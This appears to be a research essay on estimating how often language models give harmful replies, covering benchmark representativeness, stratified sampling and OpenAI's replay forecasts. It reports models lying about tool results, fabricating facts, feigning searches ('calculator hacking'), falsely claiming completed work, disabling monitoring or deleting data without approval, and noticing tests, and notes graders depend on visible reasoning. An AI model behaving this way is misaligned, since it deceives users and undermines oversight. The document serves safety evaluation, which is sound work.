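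The evidence on multi-turn conversations does not settle the value of k. The unsafe rate rose 2.4-fold from the first turn to the second in *TAF-MED*, but far more than tenfold in the branching conversations described earlier, which started with almost no unsafe replies. A limit on the ratio is least reliable when the first-turn rate is close to zero, as a clean benchmark score suggests it is.

The example also assumes that the items are independent. If AdvBench's 520 items count as only 58, one for each distinct behaviour, the bound for opening prompts rises from 0.57 to 5.0 per cent and, under the tenfold assumption, the overall bound rises from 3.7 to 33 per cent.

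Kaur suggests a less extreme correction, which divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group of near-copies and ρ measures how strongly verdicts within a group agree. With nine items per group and a ρ of 0.1, the 520 items count as about 289 independent ones, and the bound for opening prompts is about 1 per cent. Developers almost never publish what outsiders would need to estimate ρ.

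A clean score also depends on how the model generates its replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 direct requests from StrongREJECT. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is closer to how chatbots normally run, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts each. Many of these failures were rare, so the average failure rate may still have been low, but a test that always takes the most likely token can't detect them.

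### Benchmark items are not a sample of traffic

The worked example wrongly treats the 520 items as a random sample of opening messages. They are harmful requests that researchers chose or had a model write. Most real opening messages are harmless, such as requests for recipes, and are unlikely to draw a dangerous answer. The 61 per cent is therefore far above any plausible failure rate for all traffic.

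The weights should come from comparable requests in the logs, so a researcher would count how many harmful requests open a conversation, how many come later, and how many include pasted material. R is then the failure rate per harmful request. Multiplying R by the share of prompts that are harmful gives the failure rate for all traffic.

For instance, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 per cent of user prompts in WildChat's first release. If these were all the harmful requests and 39 per cent of them opened a conversation, a failure rate of 3.7 per cent per harmful request would mean a harmful reply to about 1 in 440 prompts of any kind. Both assumptions are doubtful. The flags are imperfect, and 39 per cent may be too high because users who continue an erotic story or argue with a refusal may send most of their flagged prompts in later turns.

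Correct weights would not be enough if the items in a stratum differ from the real requests in it. Kaur gives an extreme case in which a model fails only on prompts that are very rare in the test set and very common in real use. The model could get a clean score and still fail most of the time in practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each attack success rate as an estimate of a probability over some distribution of harmful goals, so researchers need to specify that distribution before comparing rates. AdvBench has no underlying distribution of this kind.

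Wording alone can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 0.02 per cent with the original wording and 45 per cent with the worst paraphrase. The second figure is an extreme because it is the highest of 25, but both versions are single short questions and would fall into the same stratum. Length and turn number therefore leave a lot of variation unexplained.

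Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark items had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the log's prompts. Harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic, so this difference is weak evidence of how well the items match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks. Flagged prompts from the chat logs are a partial substitute.

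### Reweighting the items

If a test set has at least a few items in every stratum, researchers can correct its proportions by giving each item a weight equal to the share of use it represents. This makes the average more relevant but usually less precise, because a few items may have to represent a large share of use. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

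where wᵢ is the weight of item i. With equal weights, this is just the number of items.

Suppose that 10 of 520 items represent 60 per cent of use and the other 510 represent the remaining 40 per cent. Each of the 10 has a weight of 0.06, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.0008. The effective sample size is

1 / (10 × 0.06² + 510 × 0.0008²) ≈ 28

The set therefore has an effective size of about 28 equally weighted items. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes the same problem with simulated consumers, where a panel of 10,000 can have an effective size of 100. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends also reporting the largest single weight as a share of the total, to show when one item dominates the result.

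Even 28 can overstate how much a test shows when it finds no failures. A model that fails on 26 per cent of the requests in the small group still has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 10 items. Since that group represents 60 per cent of use, the overall failure rate could be about 16 per cent, whereas the bound for 28 equally weighted items is about 10 per cent.

Reweighting can't make up for a missing stratum, because there are no items in it to weight. For clinical trials, *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) likewise requires that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of taking part. AdvBench fails the equivalent requirement for follow-ups, because it contains none. The effective sample size doesn't reflect this gap, because it is calculated only from the items in the set. If all 520 items belong to one stratum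 and have equal weights, it is 520, the highest possible value.

### The case for unrepresentative tests

A safety test can be useful without resembling ordinary traffic. Some dangerous requests are so rare that a random sample would probably contain none. Williams and colleagues, who otherwise favour testing on real conversations, give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. They consider stress tests crucial for such cases.

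Larger sets of ordinary benchmark items don't solve the problem either. Kaur calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate gets a clean score on 520 independent items, the number in AdvBench. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.5 per cent chance, so AdvBench would be likely to reveal failures that common if its items were independent. But a model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 items, or about 300,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

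A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose that a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a model would have to pass about 4,400 benchmark items in a row to give equally strong evidence that its failure rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

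A high success rate is not enough, though. Five failed attempts by a team that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones provide less evidence than one failed attempt by the first team. To find out how good an attack is, researchers need to try it on a model they know is unsafe, and developers rarely publish the result. Researchers should also count each full attempt as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies before it.

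*SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to write safety items, and instructs it to use direct phrasing, avoid role-play, and stay within three sentences and 500 characters. It justifies these instructions by saying that "Real users type concise requests, not essays". The typical prompt in the logs is concise, but long prompts contain most of the text.

A better reason is that failures on direct requests are easy to interpret. If a model explains how to steal someone's identity after a one-sentence request, misleading context can't explain the failure. If it polishes Pryce's letter, it may have failed to detect the threat, or it may have detected the threat and still treated the edit as acceptable. Direct requests are therefore a sensible minimum standard, and a model that fails them needs fixing regardless of how often people make such requests.

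Passing the short items is weaker evidence, because the results on paraphrases, pasted documents and later turns suggest that a model may refuse a direct request but comply with a similar one in another form.

An unrepresentative test is best for finding out whether a severe failure can happen at all, or whether a change to the model has fixed a known weakness. It is a poor guide to how often failures happen. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues report that the unsafe rate for extremism on this test was 0.0 per cent for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In actual use, the rate of extremist content was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively. These failures were rare for every model, but the test did not show that they had become more common.

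### Estimating rare failures

Statistical methods for rare failures also depend on which prompts people send. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating how often a model produces a certain output when its inputs come from a specified distribution. One of their methods is importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and weight each result by

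p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of input x in the original distribution and q(x) is its probability in the new one.

They tested this on small models with artificial inputs, such as strings of random Spanish tokens, for which the probability p(x) is known exactly, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send Pryce's message.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) worked on the same problem with similar models. They found that the best method depends on how heavily different errors are penalized. A method that tends to overestimate rare probabilities did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be for a catastrophic failure.

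Angell and colleagues avoid the need for p(x) by studying one prompt at a time. They alter a model's activations to make it unsafe, collect replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. The method estimates the failure rate for one prompt, but estimating the rate for a whole stratum still requires a good sample of prompts. The experiments used only single-turn requests, and extending the method to conversations would require a realistic simulated user.

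In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small test sets to predict the worst case in much larger ones. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply and extrapolated from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

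This method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the misuse experiments, because the same language model generated all the prompts. A thousand one-sentence requests could help predict the worst result among a hundred thousand similar requests, but not among follow-ups or pasted documents.

### A stratified test

A test meant to support claims about real use would include every common form of harmful request. A simple version could divide prompts by depth (opening or follow-up), length (under 100 tokens, 100 to 1,000, or more) and pasted material (present or absent), which gives 12 strata. If a model fails none of 299 independent items in a stratum, the upper bound on its failure rate there is below 1 per cent. Twelve strata would need 3,588 items, about seven times as many as AdvBench has. Researchers should also record the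 length of the whole prefix.

The items should come from a chat log, with their prefixes, and every prompt in the log should have a known chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show what can go wrong otherwise. They drew samples from a set of conversations in which people had rated every reply, making rejected replies about twice as likely to appear. When they analysed these samples as if they were random, the error did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time. A test set built from user complaints or flagged prompts could have the same problem.

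Items can have known but unequal chances of being sampled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. A model scores each post for risk, and posts with higher scores are more likely to enter the sample. Every post keeps some chance of selection, and weights correct for the unequal chances.

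The same approach would suit a chat log. Suppose 6 per cent of prompts are flagged and researchers can grade 2,000 replies. A simple random sample would include about 120 flagged prompts. If they instead take 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged prompts, the effective sample size falls to about 1,130, but the estimate of the overall failure rate can still be more precise. With failure rates of 5 per cent on flagged prompts and 0.01 per cent on the others, its standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.05 percentage points. Researchers still need the unflagged half because classifiers miss harmful requests and could easily miss a message like Pryce's.

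Grading errors matter more in such a sample than in a benchmark of harmful requests. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a grader that wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of acceptable replies as harmful roughly doubles the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore track false alarms at least as closely as missed violations.

Researchers also have to decide how many items to use in each stratum. Neyman allocation, a standard method, makes the number proportional to the stratum's share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For a yes-or-no verdict with failure rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)), so among strata with equal shares, those with failure rates closer to 50 per cent get more items. The next table uses invented shares and failure rates to compare three ways to divide 2,000 items among four strata.

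| Harmful requests | Share | Failure rate | In proportion to share | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short opening prompts | 35% | 1% | 700 | 347 | 500 |
| Short follow-ups | 45% | 5% | 900 | 976 | 500 |
| Long or pasted opening prompts | 12% | 10% | 240 | 358 | 500 |
| Long or pasted follow-ups | 8% | 20% | 160 | 319 | 500 |
| Standard error, overall rate (points) | | | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
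| Standard error, last stratum (points) | | | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate, but its advantage is small, and it requires guessing each stratum's failure rate before the test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) bases the guess on how uncertain a smaller model is about each input. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the guess as results arrive and keeps sampling strata whose variation is still unclear.

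A bad guess can make the estimate less precise. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes an allocation rule, based on an automatic judge's scores, that assigned too few human labels to the highest-scoring stratum. People approved only 77 per cent of the answers there, so that stratum still contributed a lot of uncertainty. For a first safety test, equal numbers for each form are probably better, since they reduce overall precision only slightly and provide more information about the least-studied forms.

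Some strata will still have too few real examples. Kawano and colleagues handle small groups by combining each group's own result with a prediction based on all the groups, giving the prediction more weight when the group's result is imprecise. This improved their estimates on average, but in a safety test it could hide a real problem by pulling an unusually high failure rate in a small stratum towards the rates elsewhere. Researchers who use the method should also report the unadjusted result.

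Items written for the purpose can fill the remaining gaps. For example, a benchmark could include the same harmful request as an opening prompt, as a follow-up and as a remark below a pasted document. This would show how much the failure rate changes between forms, though not how often people send each one. A measured ratio could then replace the assumption that models fail at most ten times as often on later turns as on opening prompts.

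## Does replaying real conversations close the gap?

Replaying real conversations partly closes the gap. In a replay, a new model answers messages that people sent to an older one, so the test has the same mixture of short questions, follow-ups and pasted letters as the original traffic. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5, but a few are far worse, and the method misses very rare failures. OpenAI hasn't published separate results for long prompts or late turns.

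### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick user prompts at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the prefix of each one and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each known kind, a grading model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
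5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If Pryce had typed "make it scarier" to the old model, a replay would give the new model his letter, the old model's edited version and those three words. Nobody has to write test items or decide which lengths to include. Because every prompt has the same chance of selection, each stratum appears in roughly its true proportion without weighting.

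GPT-5.2 also classed only 5.12 per cent of replays as tests, almost the same share as for the original conversations.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they replayed people's conversations with GPT-5.2 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved pipeline. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

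The next table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

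The most accurate forecast in the table is for lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the forecast was within 5 per cent of the outcome. The least accurate is for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

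Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. This result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, without which the average would favour replay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the grader for that category as less precise than the others.

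Assuming no change is hard to beat in categories whose rates barely change. Replay was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most for release decisions, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories will have them.

The researchers also compared replay with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult real prompts. Of 13 large changes in the rate, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54 per cent). The 13 changes are pooled from three releases and include only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was correct in four of four cases and Challenging Prompts in two of four.

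Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was correct in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with nine correct out of 14, compared with eight for replay.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates, apart from chance variation. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the replay set-up rather than from a change in what people were asking. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that runs ChatGPT. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of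 about 2.5.

The set-up has since improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. However, the pipeline had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the estimates it had published before GPT-5.5's release. Frequent changes to the method can easily prevent this fifth step, which makes a forecast accountable.

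### WildChat in place of private traffic

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace it. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and regenerated the last reply. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

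This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old. Replaying WildChat prompts even exposed calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 misused its browser on these prompts about as often as in real use, although the original chatbots had no web access. Replaying a log can therefore reveal a new model's failure even if nothing similar happened in the original conversations.

Individual forecasts are less reliable than the averages suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post to the main paper, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95 per cent of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

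The paper's average error factor for misaligned behaviour is 2.5 when the grader can read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it can't, while the post's averages are 3.6 and 4.0. According to a footnote, the post covers additional models, and its list has two that aren't in the paper's WildChat test, o3 and GPT-5. If these are simple averages over similar categories, the error factors for those two models must have averaged about 5. Neither source found that hiding the reasoning ruined the forecasts, which is useful for outside auditors, who usually can't see a model's reasoning.

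Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in six categories that they connect with agents, including false claims about completed work and calculator hacking. They report that "raw multiplicative errors were about 37× larger" there than in the other categories. This can't be a ratio of ordinary averages of the same error factor, which averages 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories. The factor is never below 1, so the six categories would have to average at least 37, and all eight at least 28.

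The post does not explain the difference. A few extreme ratios may dominate the 37, or the 37 may be based on a different definition of error. Forecasts for these six categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which accounts for chance variation in rare events. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the 37 is a poor guide to the size of a typical error.

### What this says about form

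About 67 per cent of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had two user turns or fewer, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. These old and mostly short chats still predicted common failures in current traffic fairly well. They should have been nearly useless for this if the form of a conversation determined most of a model's behaviour. This counts against the strongest claims about mismatch, such as the idea that tests on short prompts are uninformative about real use.

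The replay result is much weaker evidence in favour of AdvBench or HarmBench, neither of which was in the comparison. The researchers regenerated the last reply in each conversation, so roughly a third of the replays answered a user's third prompt or a later one. The sample also included ordinary requests and whatever text people had pasted. Even Challenging Prompts consists of real conversations, so its poorer forecasts reflect how OpenAI selected the prompts and are not evidence about length.

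The main experiment gave each user prompt an equal chance of selection, so a conversation with ten prompts counted ten times as much as a conversation with one. The WildChat test counted each conversation once, which gave opening prompts more weight than they have in WildChat itself. In the first WildChat release, about 59 per cent of final replies answer an opening prompt, compared with 39 per cent of all replies.

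None of the published results are broken down by prompt length or turn number, and an accurate total can hide large differences between forms. Suppose that a model fails on 10 out of 100,000 opening prompts and 40 out of 100,000 follow-ups. If follow-ups are 40 per cent of real traffic but 20 per cent of the replayed sample, then

real rate = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 per 100,000

forecast = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 per 100,000

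The forecast is off by a factor of 1.4, well below WildChat's average error, even though follow-ups are four times as risky as opening requests. The sample contains half as many follow-ups as it should, so the error would stay below a factor of 2 even if they were a thousand times as risky. If the sample contained no follow-ups, the error would have no upper limit. A log with the wrong proportions can therefore give useful forecasts where a benchmark made up entirely of opening requests might fail badly.

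OpenAI could test this with data it already has. At 63.4 cases per 100,000 replies, the roughly 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's release would include about 440 flagged for harassment, enough to compare opening prompts with follow-ups. At 4.6 cases per 100,000, only about 32 would be flagged for extremism, too few to also split by length.

Another experiment suggests that prompt form may matter less for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They ranked the models on the results and compared this ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates multi-turn conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had Petri results, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs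 of these models in the same order.

This agreement is striking because real chats and synthetic attacks are very different tests. But the researchers acknowledge that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as hallucination or badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious ones. Newer models also do better on both tests, and any two tests that track general progress would rank models similarly. The choice of judge could have favoured OpenAI's models, though using o3 instead changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs.

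### What a replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their pipeline could not process them. A contract pasted into the chat box could therefore be in the sample, but the same contract attached as a PDF could not. They also excluded API traffic, business accounts and Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects. The same exclusions applied to the outcomes, so the published error rates don't measure how accurate the forecasts are for ChatGPT as a whole.

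A replay also regenerates only one reply. Suppose the old model made Pryce's letter more threatening, and he then asked for something scarier still. The replay tests how the new model continues from there. If the new model would have refused the first request, Pryce might never have sent the second, and the replay would overstate the risk. A replay can also understate the risk when a careful old model kept a conversation safe and the new one would not have. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for the average forecast, but large errors are still possible in the few conversations where a model's early mistake changes the rest of the conversation.

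The clearest limit of replay is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that replay in its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has only a 63 per cent chance of containing a case. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would probably not appear in a sample that size, which is why OpenAI presents replay as an addition to adversarial testing.

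New kinds of failure have to be even more common to be detected. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, finding nothing rules out only new failures more frequent than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Their evidence that the audit works comes from one case, a simulated release of GPT-5.1, in which it found calculator hacking, a fairly common failure in that model.

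The graders are another weak point. The same graders label both the forecasts and the outcomes, so if they missed half of all harassment in both, the forecast could look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high. To detect deception, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would become less useful if future models revealed less of their intentions there.

### Agents, newer logs and independent checks

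Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model can't safely repeat a command that deletes files from a live server. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. They gave a judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model lacked these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had them. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge could not tell the two apart.

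Later results were slightly less convincing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks its staff had given earlier models, and the judge chose the simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so the last comparison does not separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of simulating the tools. Still, the close match that GPT-5.2 showed in ordinary chat does not seem to carry over fully to agents.

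The forecast was encouraging. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, and Sol received 73 on the same tasks. Such actions include disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval. The difference was about as large on tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested. Staff coding sessions are probably a poor sample of how customers use agents, and OpenAI treats these results only as evidence about internal risk.

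Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of long conversations, tool use and work spread over several sessions. The larger WildChat release is newer than the first, but its conversations have fewer turns on average. *RAW* (2026), which studies how users react to refusals, had to exclude WildChat's o1-mini conversations because they all ended at "turn 2", presumably the chatbot's first reply. The larger release has tens of thousands of flagged prompts per model, which would make a replay far more informative about harmful requests. ShareChat is also more recent and has longer conversations, so it would be a better source for testing late turns, although its material is self-selected.

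Researchers who reuse WildChat often remove the features that make a replay realistic. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) builds its benchmark from only the first user message of each conversation. *Would this change your answer?* keeps the earlier turns, but only from transcripts of 400 to 8,000 characters, and it drops any prompt above 4,096 tokens. Its examples of tool use and system prompts come from three other datasets and make up less than 9 per cent of the mixture. These choices suit the two studies, but neither dataset could replace WildChat in a replay.

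No outside group appears to have replicated OpenAI's results. Anyone can replay a public log through a new model and grade the replies, but only a company with its own traffic can check the forecasts against real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related practice at the bank Nubank, which runs new versions of its customer-service agents through batches of 100 simulated sessions before customers use them. Any tool that would change an account returns a synthetic response. These runs caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to decide which versions to try on customers and relies on live results for the final decision.
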